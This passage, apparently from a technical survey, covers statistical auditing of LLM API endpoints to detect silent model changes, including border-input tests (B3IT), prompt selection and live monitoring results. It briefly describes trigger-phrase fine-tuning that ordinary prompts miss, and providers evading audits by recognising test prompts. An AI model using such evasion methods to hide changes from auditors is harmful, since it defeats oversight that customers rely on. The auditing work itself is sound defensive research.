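
If m randomly chosen prompts all show no change, the auditor can be 95% confident only that less than 1 − 0.05^(1/m) of the workload is affected. This limit is 45% with five prompts, 11% with 25 and 1.2% with 250. These figures assume that the test detects every affected prompt, so the true limits are higher, particularly with few samples per prompt.

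*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) takes the same approach to benchmark scores, dividing a fixed number of API calls among test questions, wordings of each question, and repeats. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance, so the method adds new questions until it has used them all, and only then adds new wordings. Reallocating the calls this way roughly halved the error.

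A result can be significant only when the prompts are treated as fixed. Feng and colleagues used 50 test items to compare how sensitive two LLM judges, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-3, are to prompt wording. They estimated a difference of −0.0125. The interval ran from −0.0207 to −0.0044 when they treated the items as fixed, but widened to include zero, from −0.0256 to 0.0005, when they allowed for the choice of items.

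Power also depends on which prompts the auditor chooses. The 79% power that Gao and colleagues found against 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 8B is an average over ten sets of 25 prompts, with a standard error of 8 points. This implies a standard deviation of about 25 points between sets.

### A rule for choosing the split

To support a claim about a whole workload, the auditor should use as many different prompts as the budget allows and collect the fewest replies per prompt that the statistic permits, which is one for a pooled score and two for the MMD.

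If the auditor only needs to know whether the endpoint has changed, they should first use a pilot or a simulation to estimate what share of prompts react. For a test that compares replies prompt by prompt, m should be the smallest number of prompts that keeps the chance of choosing no reacting prompt below 5%. This is 5 if half of all prompts react, 9 if 30% do and 29 if 10% do. The auditor should spend the rest of the budget on repeating those prompts. If that gives too few replies per prompt to detect the target change, the auditor needs a larger N or a better way to find prompts that react.

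## Choosing prompts that reveal small changes

Gao and colleagues measured how much the type of prompt matters by running the Hamming test with ten kinds of prompt set on the same altered copies of Llama-3 8B. Each set had 20 or 25 prompts, and the other settings matched their main comparison of test statistics. The table gives the test's power for nine of the ten kinds.

| Prompts | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
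| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| HumanEval (coding) | 99% | 100% | 32% |
| Wikipedia, English | 98% | 49% | 11% |
| Wikipedia, Russian | 98% | 71% | 24% |
| Wikipedia, German | 98% | 71% | 27% |
| Wikipedia, Spanish | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia, French | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia, all five languages | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Wikipedia and UltraChat | 81% | 100% | 10% |
| Wikipedia, UltraChat and HumanEval | 95% | 100% | 35% |

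The tenth set, chat prompts from UltraChat, detected the watermark in 89% of trials and the 4-bit version in all of them.

Prompt choice mattered little for detecting the watermark but a great deal for detecting 8-bit quantization. The watermark raises the scores of a favoured group of tokens at every step, whatever the prompt, so almost any text reveals it. Quantization rounds the weights, and the effect of that varies with the prompt.

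Gao and colleagues could not predict which prompts would work best from how open-ended the task was or whether the set mixed different kinds of prompt. The chat prompts exposed the 4-bit version as reliably as the coding problems did, although open-ended tasks allow more varied replies, which might hide a change. Mixing prompts did not consistently lower power, since the five languages together detected the 8-bit version more often than English, German or Russian alone.

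The paper doesn't explain why French and Spanish prompts worked so well. The mixed-language result may come mostly from those two languages, which supply about ten of the 25 prompts on average. If so, a random set with fewer French and Spanish prompts would have less power, which could explain why the result varied so much between sets.

Mixing prompt sources doesn't guarantee sensitivity, however. A mix of Wikipedia and UltraChat prompts detected the 8-bit version in only 10% of trials. The Hamming test averages over prompts, so a prompt unaffected by the model change adds noise but no signal.

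The best prompts also depend on the test statistic. With the exact-match kernel, the French prompts detected the 8-bit version in 5% of trials instead of 100%, while the coding problems detected it in 16%. An auditor should therefore compare prompts with the statistic they plan to use in the real test.

### Coding, chat and maths prompts compared

In the 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues tested 15 endpoints on all three tasks. The Wikipedia prompts flagged three of them, and HumanEval and UltraChat flagged five each. These are the rejection rates for three endpoints on which the tasks disagreed:

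| Endpoint | Wikipedia | HumanEval | UltraChat |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Amazon Bedrock, Llama-3 8B | 7% | 48% | 100% |
| Fireworks AI, Llama-3.1 8B | 4% | 100% | 90% |
| Groq, Llama-3.1 8B | 7% | 98% | 35% |

Gao and colleagues suggest that coding and chat prompts may be more sensitive to changes such as quantization because they require more knowledge. But replies to those prompts could also be up to 250 tokens long, compared with 50 for the Wikipedia prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. In the audit, the coding and chat prompts made their own 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B far easier to detect than the Wikipedia prompts did, but not their 8-bit copy. The live endpoints may also have differed from the reference in ways other than precision.

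Zhu and colleagues compared real chat messages from the WildChat dataset, programming tasks from BigCodeBench and problems from the MATH benchmark, limiting every reply to 30 tokens. The table shows the average power of their rank-based test as the share of requests sent to the quantized model rises from 0% to 100%.

| Model and change | Chat | Coding | Maths |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
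| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Coding prompts were never the most effective, and chat prompts did best against all three 4-bit versions. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, average power stayed near the false-alarm rate of 0.05 on every task. These results cast doubt on the idea that knowledge-intensive prompts are generally better, although a 30-token limit could hide differences that appear later in code.

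### Why fine-tuning affects unrelated prompts

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3 8B separately on two datasets of 1,000 examples, one of Wikipedia extracts and one of code, using a small learning rate (10⁻⁶). They tested each one on Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data (42 updates), the Hamming test detected both versions with more than 50% power, even though one had been fine-tuned only on code. Power rose sooner for the version trained on Wikipedia.

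This happens because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If training changes each weight θₖ by a small amount Δθₖ, the score of token i on prompt x changes by about

Δzᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ (∂zᵢ(x)/∂θₖ) Δθₖ.

Training on code sets the Δθₖ to make the code examples more likely. It does not keep the sum at zero for prompts about a bank or a film, so the scores for those prompts usually change too.

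Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect with LoRA. They trained Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers, and tested them on ordinary chat messages. Their test detected the change within the first pass through the data (about 16 updates). LoRA training strong enough to alter behaviour may be easier to detect than TinyChange's mild LoRA copies suggest.

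### Narrow changes that ordinary prompts can miss

Some changes barely affect unrelated prompts. A provider could fine-tune a model to behave differently only when a trigger phrase appears, and include ordinary examples in the training to keep its other replies the same. Scores on prompts without the trigger might still move, but probably too little for an auditor to detect with an affordable number of queries.

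A filter that sends requests on one topic to another model can be even harder to find, because it leaves the output distribution for all other prompts unchanged. If the topic appears in one in a thousand of the auditor's candidate prompts, a random set of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including it. The auditor therefore has to write prompts about the topics that matter.

System prompts vary in how widely they affect replies. Zhu and colleagues added three jailbreaking system prompts to Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B, and their test detected each one from ordinary chat messages with an average power of at least 0.86. Such prompts change how the model replies in general. An instruction about how to discuss one company is also sent with every request, but it may have little visible effect on replies about other subjects. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered system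 prompts affected Grok, the chatbot on X, so auditors have reason to include prompts on sensitive topics.

### What makes a prompt sensitive

For small changes, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues show that the power of the best possible test on the first token depends on one quantity:

n × Var(Δz) / T²

Here Var(Δz) is the variance of the score changes across tokens, weighted by each token's probability. If every score rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same. A change in the score of a token that almost never appears adds very little to the variance.

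With two possible tokens, the variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of the first token and d is the shift in the gap between their scores. A prompt is therefore sensitive only if its next token is uncertain and the model change shifts the score gap. The table shows how many replies per side a test needs at T = 1 to detect a shift of 0.1 with 80% power at α = 0.05, using the approximate formula for two possible replies.

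| Probability of the likelier token | Replies per side |
| :- | :- |
| 50% | about 6,300 |
| 90% | about 17,000 |
| 99% | about 160,000 |

The same shift in the scores takes about 25 times as many replies to detect when one answer has a 99% probability as when two answers are equally likely. Lowering the temperature increases the advantage of using prompts with nearly tied tokens, which is the basis of border inputs.

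Uncertainty in a prompt's replies is easy to measure, but it isn't enough to make the prompt sensitive to a change. A given change can move the score gap on one prompt but not on another with equally uncertain replies. Very varied replies also increase the number of samples a test needs, so the most useful prompts have a few likely replies with similar probabilities.

### Screening candidate prompts

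If the model has published weights, the auditor can screen prompts locally and pay for API replies only when the real test begins:

1. Collect several hundred candidate prompts from different tasks, topics and languages.
2. Build altered copies of the model that represent the changes of interest, such as an 8-bit version and a lightly fine-tuned one.
3. For each prompt, measure the distance between the reference and each copy with the planned statistic, and divide it by the noise seen when the reference is compared with itself.
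4. Choose a set of prompts that covers all the target changes.
5. Draw new replies from the reference and from altered copies that played no part in the selection, and use these to estimate the test's power.

Choosing the prompts with the highest average score can leave a gap in the fourth step. Suppose three prompts have these signal-to-noise ratios:

| Prompt | 8-bit version | Fine-tuned version | Average |
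| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.60 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

The two highest averages belong to A and B, but neither reacts much to fine-tuning. A and C together cover both changes.

Screening prompts can save many replies. In the earlier two-colour example, the test had much more power when the change affected replies to every prompt than when it affected only three in ten. Successful screening raises the share of affected prompts, which increases power without adding replies to the test.

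An auditor cannot alter a closed model's weights to test which prompts reveal a change, so they have to choose prompts for which the model's reply is uncertain. To find these, the auditor sends each candidate prompt several times and keeps those that produce more than one common reply. The auditor pays for these requests, although in monitoring the cost is spread over many later checks. Access to log probabilities reduces the need for this search, partly because prompt length then hardly matters.

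### False alarms from reused screening data

Like other pilot data, the screening replies cannot double as the reference sample, even if every later API reply is new.

Suppose the auditor sends 200 candidate prompts 20 times each, looking for prompts that split evenly between "blue" and "green". Unknown to the auditor, every candidate has a 20% chance of producing "blue". By luck, the five prompts that look most even will together have produced about 42 "blue" replies out of 100. If the auditor stores those 100 replies as the reference and later collects 100 new ones from the unchanged endpoint, about 20 will be "blue". A test at α = 0.05 will report a change about 97% of the time.

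Drawing 100 new reference replies from the five chosen prompts, a small addition to the 4,000 already used for screening, brings the false-alarm rate back to about 5%. Real candidate prompts have different underlying probabilities, so the bias is usually smaller than in this example, but some of the prompts that look best will always do so by chance.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues separate the two stages by using three replies per candidate to find border inputs, then sampling the chosen inputs again to estimate their distributions.

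Selecting prompts also inflates estimates of power, because prompts chosen to separate the reference from one particular 8-bit copy will detect a different change less reliably. The fifth step above therefore uses altered copies that the auditor did not use for selection.

### Designing prompts from the model's internals

Auditors can also construct sensitive prompts instead of searching for them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite two such methods, ESF (Bai and colleagues, 2025) and TRAP (Gubri and colleagues, 2024). These methods use model internals such as embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) or gradients, which show how the model's output responds to small changes in the input.

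Both methods need these internals, so an auditor could use an open model's weights to prepare prompts for its API, but an outsider could not do the same for a closed model. Optimised prompts may also look unlike anything a customer would write.

### Choosing queries as the replies arrive

Screening fixes the prompts before the test, whereas adaptive sampling uses the early replies to choose the remaining queries. *Did the Model Change?* (2021), by Chen, Cai and colleagues, introduced an adaptive method called MASA for classifier APIs, which assign labels to inputs such as images.

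MASA estimates how an API's confusion matrix, which records how often the API gives each label to inputs of each true class, has changed. It starts with the old matrix and a large labelled dataset, which it divides into groups. It chooses a group based on how uncertain the estimate is for each one, then sends the API a random item from that group. It updates the estimate and repeats these steps until it uses up the query budget or meets a stopping rule.

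For example, suppose an API labels 99% of easy images correctly but only half of difficult ones, and 80% of the images in the dataset are easy. If an auditor splits 1,000 queries in the same proportion, 800 easy and 200 difficult, the standard error of the API's estimated accuracy is 0.76 percentage points. Using 444 easy and 556 difficult images instead reduces it to 0.57 points. The original split would need about 1,800 queries to reach that precision. An adaptive method saves somewhat less because it must use some queries to learn which group's results vary more.

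The idea could carry over to language models, with prompts grouped by language or task. After a few replies in each language, an auditor looking for 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 8B might concentrate on French and Spanish. However, MASA relies on correct labels, which most chat prompts don't have. Choosing each prompt based on earlier replies also alters the test statistic's distribution when the model hasn't changed, so the auditor would have to run the whole adaptive procedure repeatedly on an unchanged model to find a valid threshold.

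### Simple choices as test prompts

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses prompts written to tell models apart. They ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Language models tend to favour certain options even when asked to choose at random, and the favourites differ between models. The paper uses five such prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, and compares how often each answer appears with its frequency in 1,000 stored reference replies per prompt.

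The experiments covered 16 recent models, including gpt-6-luna and claude-sonnet-5.5. With 50 API replies per prompt, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four claimed models in the budget analysis. With 10 replies per prompt, accuracy fell to 97.8% for deepseek-flash and 91.5% for glm-5.3. The experiments tested replacing one model entirely with another, so they don't measure how well the prompts detect quantization or light fine-tuning.

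The method also limits the damage from prompts that fail to react. It calculates a p-value for each of the m prompts and combines them with the Cauchy combination test:

S = (1/m) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(S)/π

A very small p-value produces a very large term, so one revealing prompt can dominate the result. If one of the five p-values is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is 0.005. Fisher's method, an older rule based on the product of the p-values, gives 0.036.

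However, a p-value close to 1 produces an equally large negative term. Changing one of the 0.5s to 0.999 cancels the strong evidence and raises the combined value to 0.5. The published procedure assigns a p-value of 1 when both endpoints give only one answer to a prompt, which the formula turns into minus infinity. Auditors should leave such prompts out or cap their p-values before combining them.

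*KBF* (2026) takes another approach to prompt choice, using questions near the limit of what a model knows.

### Prompts that a provider can recognise

A dishonest provider could hide a change by recognising test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. It could easily spot a request to pick a random colour, or the same prompt sent 50 times, which ordinary customers rarely do. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider could detect such patterns through prompt caching, which stores work from earlier requests for reuse. Their test sends each of 100 real chat messages to the API once, which looks much more like normal traffic.

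Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works. Such a provider might predict which prompts would produce unusual ranks and send only those to the true model.

Providers have no reason to evade a test for accidental faults or announced updates, so the auditor can use strange, repetitive prompts, which are sensitive to small changes.

### Sensitive prompts and the customer's own prompts

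The most sensitive prompts may not resemble a particular customer's requests. If an auditor tests Llama-3 8B in French, a company that uses the model only in English could receive a correct alarm about a change that hardly affects the replies it gets. Testing only in English could miss a change that matters to a company with French customers.

The auditor can run a small, sensitive set of prompts at every check and a larger test only after an alarm, so the customer doesn't pay for the larger test every time. The larger test uses prompts drawn at random from the customer's real requests and measures how much the change affects the customer's work.

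But this arrangement misses any change, such as a new rule about one topic, that affects the customer's requests without affecting any of the sensitive prompts. To catch these changes, the auditor can also run the larger test on a fixed schedule, such as monthly, and divide α between the scheduled test and the frequent checks.

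## Using low temperature and tied first tokens

At temperature zero, most prompts don't reveal a small change to a model, because the same first token has the highest score before and after it. On a border input, two tokens are tied for the highest score. A small change can therefore change the output, because if it raises one token's score even slightly, the model returns that token every time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used this idea to build a change detector called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. B3IT needs only text from the API and uses just the first token of each reply.

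### How temperature magnifies a small change

The formula that turns scores into probabilities divides every score by the temperature T, so a low temperature magnifies the differences between scores. Suppose a prompt has only two likely first tokens, A and B, and an update raises A's score by 0.01. If the two were tied before, A's probability rises from 50% to

1 / (1 + exp(−0.01/T)).

The table compares this prompt with one on which A already led B by 1. The sample sizes come from the formula for two possible replies, with 80% power at α = 0.05.

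| Temperature | Tied: probability of A | Replies per side | A ahead by 1: probability of A | Replies per side |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | about 630,000 | 73.1% → 73.3% | about 800,000 |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | about 6,300 | 99.9955% → 99.9959% | about 36 million |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 66 | 100% → 100% | more than 10⁴⁴ |

At temperature 1, the two prompts are almost equally poor at detecting the change. Each tenfold cut in temperature reduces the number of queries needed with the tied prompt by a factor of about a hundred, while the other prompt becomes useless because B almost never appears. At T = 0.001, the change would raise A's probability on the tied prompt from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of replies would be enough to show it.

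### The signal-to-noise ratio and the best achievable power

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove a limit on how well any test of the first token can do. Let vᵢ be the rate at which token i's score changes as the model's weights move in a given direction, and let pᵢ be the token's probability at temperature T. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a prompt for that direction is given by

SNR² = (1/T²) × Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ.

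This is the earlier measure of a prompt's sensitivity, the variance of the score changes divided by T², for one unit of movement in the weights. The signal is the shift in the token probabilities, and the noise is the randomness of sampling tokens.

Suppose the weights move a distance ε and the auditor draws n replies. As n grows and ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the power of the best possible test approaches

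power = Φ(ε√n × SNR − z),

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. If the SNR is zero, the power is 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. It reaches 80% when ε√n × SNR is 2.49.

This is an upper limit on power, because the best possible test uses the exact form of both distributions and only has to identify which one produced the replies. For the tied prompt at T = 0.1, it would need about 2,500 API replies. The ordinary two-sample test needs 6,300 on each side because it has to estimate both distributions and detect a shift in either direction.

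A second theorem describes what happens to the SNR as the temperature approaches zero:

- **One token has the highest score.** The SNR falls to zero. If the leading token is ahead by Δ, the variance shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/T), which outpaces the growth of 1/T².
- **Two or more tokens tie for the highest score.** The SNR grows without limit. The variance settles at a fixed value while 1/T² keeps growing.

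The exception is a change that moves all the tied tokens' scores by the same amount, which leaves them tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove that almost no direction of change does this. The model's last layer has separate weights for each token, so a random change to those weights alone would break the tie.

A provider's update doesn't move the model in a random direction, however, and the theorem doesn't predict how far apart the update will push two particular tokens, which is a reason to use several border inputs. The power formula assumes a large n, so it explains why border inputs work but can't be used to choose a sample size for a test that draws three replies per prompt.

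### Choosing the temperature

A very low temperature helps only with prompts whose top tokens are tied or nearly tied. If two tokens' scores differ by a small gap g, the SNR for a small shift between them peaks at T ≈ 0.42g, where the likelier token has a probability of about 92%. With a gap of 0.1, the best temperature is about 0.04, and the test needs about 1/176 as many replies as at T = 1. Lowering the temperature further to 0.01 loses nearly all of that gain.

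Without access to the scores, the auditor doesn't know g. B3IT avoids the problem by setting the temperature to the lowest value the API accepts and keeping only prompts that still give more than one answer. On live APIs, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found border inputs on more endpoints when they raised the temperature above zero, but those inputs were less sensitive.

A longer reply at temperature zero contains many points where the top tokens are almost equally likely. A small change to the model can alter the choice at any of them, and the rest of the text may then differ. Rounding noise can have the same effect, as it did in the Feynman experiment. With a one-token reply to a chosen prompt, noise can affect only one token choice, and the auditor can measure that effect in advance.

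Some APIs fix the temperature or ignore the customer's setting. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* lists overriding decoding settings among the changes a reseller can make without the customer seeing them. The search for border inputs provides a rough check for this. At temperature zero, only a few per cent of short prompts should give varying outputs, so if most of them do, the endpoint is probably sampling at a higher temperature. Border inputs lose their advantage at higher temperatures, as the first row of the table shows.

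### Why exact ties occur

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues observed many tied scores, although in theory scores are real numbers and two are never exactly equal. They attribute the ties to rounding and to nondeterminism in the servers.

Rounding can make close scores equal. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.03 and 19.98 both become 20. A different batch size can then push one of the two scores a step higher. This nondeterminism changes the chosen token from one request to the next, even at temperature zero.

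The variation at temperature zero may therefore come from the server's arithmetic rather than a random draw. A server using the batch-invariant kernels that Thinking Machines tested would return the same token every time, even when the top tokens are tied, so an auditor would have to look for border inputs at a small positive temperature.

Temperature zero also behaves differently from temperatures just above it. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin measured how many requests it takes to find a border input on 93 endpoints. As the temperature fell, the results approached a limit, but the results at exactly zero didn't match it. Chauvin calls this a mystery and suggests that providers have special rules for temperature zero. For example, many programs skip the random draw at zero and choose the token with the highest score, or the one that comes first in the vocabulary if there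 is a tie. This could explain a jump, because a two-way tie would give one answer at zero and two at 0.001. Whatever the cause, the auditor should use the same temperature for the reference and detection samples.

### Finding border inputs and checking them

B3IT has an initial stage, which the auditor runs once, and a detection stage, which the auditor repeats:

1. Make a list of very short candidate prompts, ideally one token each.
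2. Send each candidate three times at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce more than one first token. Stop when there are enough, usually five.
3. Send each of the five border inputs another 50 times and store the replies as the reference sample.
4. At each check, send each border input three times and calculate the total variation distance between the new replies and the stored ones. Average the five distances and compare the result with a threshold.

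For the first step, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues took single tokens from the vocabularies of 11 public tokenizers. Claude's tokenizer isn't public, so for Claude models they began with the strings that most of those tokenizers encode as a single token.

Testing each candidate with three draws requires close to the fewest requests. If 1% of candidates are evenly split border inputs, the paper's cost formula gives an average of 400 requests per border input found with two draws, 399 with three and 456 with four. Three draws also find 75% of these inputs, compared with 50% for two draws, which helps when the list of candidates is limited.

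The filter is also most likely to keep the most sensitive prompts. If a prompt gives one token with probability p and another the rest of the time, three draws produce both tokens with probability 3p(1 − p), and the variance in the SNR is also proportional to p(1 − p). A prompt with an even split passes 75% of the time, and one with a 95–5 split passes 14% of the time.

### How often three draws agree by chance

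On an unchanged endpoint, a border input with two equally likely tokens gives the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (½)³ = 25%, so one such run is weak evidence of a change. The probability that all five prompts do this is 0.25⁵ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

The average distance also depends on how many prompts give three identical replies. If the stored replies to a prompt are split 25–25, three identical new replies have a distance of 0.5 from them, and a two-to-one split has a distance of 1/6. The average over five prompts reaches 0.5 only if all five give three identical replies, and 0.43 if four do. The table shows how often each threshold triggers an alarm when a change makes some of the prompts return only one of their two tokens.

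| Prompts that have settled on one token | Alarm if all five agree | Alarm if at least four agree |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 (no change) | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6% | 44% |
| 4 | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The lower threshold is usually better for a single test because the test can still detect a change if one prompt doesn't react. If the new model returns a token that never appeared in the reference sample, the distance for that prompt can reach 1, which makes the change easier to detect.

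The experiments used the average distance, but the paper's pseudocode reports a change if the set of tokens in the new replies differs from the stored set on any one prompt. The pseudocode's rule is a poor choice for an auditor. With five evenly split prompts and three draws each, it would raise a false alarm in 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of checks. Lowering that rate to 1% would take ten draws per prompt.

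Real border inputs are rarely split so evenly. If each of the five gives one token 80% of the time, then in 3.8% of checks on an unchanged endpoint, every input will give the same reply all three times. That is nearly forty times as often as with even splits. Replies can also be correlated, because three requests sent at the same moment may share a batch and get the same rounding. The auditor should therefore spread requests out and set the threshold from repeated checks of the unchanged endpoint.

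When a change makes a border input settle on one token, errors fall much faster with extra draws than the inverse-square law suggests, because each draw halves the chance that an unchanged prompt returns the same token every time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove that with n draws from one evenly split prompt, no test can have false-alarm and miss rates that sum to less than 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. With n = 3 this limit is about 6%, which is too high for a test that uses only one prompt.

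### Results on altered models

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tested B3IT in the same 2026 comparison as the Hamming and accuracy tests. The nine open-weight models had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the smallest alteration removed about one weight in a million. To find border inputs, the researchers sent 20,000 candidate prompts to each model while simulating traffic from other users to add realistic noise. Depending on the model, between 105 and 1,182 of the candidates (0.5% to 6%) were border inputs.

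With 5 prompts and 3 draws per prompt, B3IT reached an average ROC AUC of 0.9. The next-best text-only method at the same cost, the Hamming test at temperature zero, averaged 0.61. B3IT also came close to the log-probability method of Chauvin and colleagues, although it used only text output.

For models fine-tuned on a single example, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. If the test statistic followed a bell curve, this would correspond to a power of only about 23% at α = 0.01. That is impressive for 15 one-token replies and such a slight change, but an auditor who needs a firm verdict from a single check should collect more replies. One who monitors continuously can wait for later checks to confirm a suspicion.

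The comparison favors B3IT in one respect, because its prompts were chosen separately for each model, while the Hamming and accuracy tests used ordinary prompts. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the search for sensitive prompts rather than from the test itself. Running the Hamming test on border inputs would help to separate the two, though the tests would be nearly the same with one-token replies.

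One model, OLMo-2 7B, gave the same first token for every candidate prompt, so the researchers generated two tokens and used the second. An auditor who finds no border inputs on an endpoint can try the same method.

### How many live endpoints have border inputs

For the live search, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues selected 131 endpoints on OpenRouter, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They kept the two cheapest endpoints for each model and each provider, and dropped any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens. The results may therefore not hold for the most expensive models.

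| Search | At least one border input | At least five |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1,000 candidate prompts | 73% | 66% |
| 2,000 candidate prompts | 76% | 69% |
| 2,000, including endpoints that must reason first | 78% | 69% |

Doubling the number of candidates added little, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain why some endpoints had no border inputs. The standard design with five prompts would work on about two thirds of the endpoints. For most of them, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests.

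Reasoning models are harder to test because they write a chain of thought before the answer. The researchers first tried switching the reasoning off. If the API didn't allow that, they set the smallest reasoning allowance that produced any output and used the first word of the reasoning. This workaround uses extra tokens on every request, and it fails when a model always reasons and the provider hides the reasoning, as Amazon Bedrock did for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The conference abstract therefore claims only that border inputs are easy to find on the non-reasoning endpoints tested.

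The number of border inputs found depends on the provider as well as the model. In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, the researchers found about 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none in nearly 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock. In the later search, Llama-3.1 8B had 11 border inputs on Novita's endpoint and none on Cerebras's or SambaNova's. Hardware, precision or the handling of temperature zero could each explain the differences between providers.

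### Twenty-three days of monitoring

The earlier search found 53 endpoints with at least one border input, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked each once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. They chose 0.5 because it is the distance between an even split and a single token.

Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's changelog confirmed one change, the replacement of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Two more involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced on January 23 that it would redirect requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1, and the researchers suggest that these two companies may have done the same. This is a guess, since one company's announcement is weak evidence of what its competitors did. The remaining five changes have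 no public explanation.

With five evenly split prompts and independent replies, an unchanged endpoint would reach an average distance of 0.5 on about one day in 1,024, so chance would almost never produce the four such days in a row that the rule requires. But a lasting change in hardware or traffic could also keep the distance high for days, so the eight cases are good evidence that the replies changed but weaker evidence that the weights did.

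The count probably leaves out some real changes. Changes in the first or last few days could not meet the four-day condition, nor could faults that lasted only a day or two. The threshold is also high. If the stored replies to a prompt are split 60–40 and the new model always gives the more common token, the distance is only 0.4. A change that made the most common token more frequent for all five prompts would therefore go uncounted. There is no independent record of what the providers did, so the experiment can't establish a false-alarm rate or a detection rate.

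Chauvin writes that the monitoring continues on "a good number of APIs" and that the team plans a website with live results.

### Border inputs belong to one model and one server setup

Border inputs found on one endpoint are of little use on another. To measure this, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues calculated how much the odds that a prompt is a border input on one endpoint rise if it is a border input on another:

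| Pair of endpoints | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Same model, different providers | 2.40 | 2.12 to 2.72 |
| Different models | 1.07 | 1.04 to 1.11 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no connection. The researchers consider the value of 1.07 a good sign, because a detector needs prompts that stop being border inputs when the model changes.

The value of 2.40 is less reassuring. If 2% of candidates are border inputs on the second provider's endpoint, a border input on the first provider's endpoint has only about a 5% chance of also being one on the second. The true overlap for identical weights could be larger, because the three-draw search misses some border inputs and the providers may store the weights at different precisions. Even so, the low figure suggests that ties depend heavily on how the provider runs the model, so moving the same weights to other hardware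 could look much like an update.

Other monitoring shows that this is a practical problem. Leshin and colleagues received an alarm about an endpoint run by Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. In November, nearly every check of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, triggered none. Their Stability Monitor doesn't use border inputs, which are designed to react to the slightest shift in the scores and would probably raise at least as many alarms of this kind.

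Whether such an alarm counts as false depends on the auditor's purpose. A researcher who needs reproducible output may want to know about new hardware, but a customer who suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper model does not want to investigate every repair. That customer can run the larger test on real requests after each alarm.

### Searching again after a change

Leshin and colleagues object that B3IT needs a separate search for every endpoint and may need a new one after every change. The theory supports this objection, because once a prompt has settled on one token, its SNR at low temperature is close to zero. An auditor who keeps using the old prompts after an alarm could therefore miss the next small change.

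Stability Monitor uses the same prompts on every endpoint and at every check. Like B3IT, its published version uses only the first token of each reply, which it converts into a vector. But it needs 800 requests per check, compared with 15 for B3IT, and a check typically takes up to ten minutes, or several hours if the provider limits the request rate. B3IT's search for new border inputs costs little enough to repeat after each confirmed change. Fixed prompts are more useful for comparing providers with one another, which border inputs can't do well.

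The auditor should keep the old border inputs after a change. If they produce the original mix of answers again, the provider has probably restored the earlier model.

Leshin and colleagues did not test B3IT's accuracy or its false-alarm rate, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The benchmark and live results both come from the team that designed the method. The team's code is public, so a replication would be inexpensive. The most useful one would run B3IT for several weeks on a server whose operator keeps the weights fixed but varies the hardware and load, to show how many alarms these infrastructure changes cause on their own.

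## Using log probabilities or a local copy of the model

Border inputs work even when the API returns only text, but the auditor has to search for them on every endpoint. If the API returns log probabilities, almost any prompt works, and ten one-token requests are enough for a sensitive check. An auditor with a local copy of the model can instead compare each paid API reply with any number of free replies from the local copy.

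### Why a probability reveals more than a token

Suppose an update doubles a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. An auditor who sees only text would need about 23,500 replies from each version of the model to detect this with 80% power at α = 0.05, because the token rarely appears. If the API lists the token's log probability, one request to each version shows it rising from −6.91 to −6.21.

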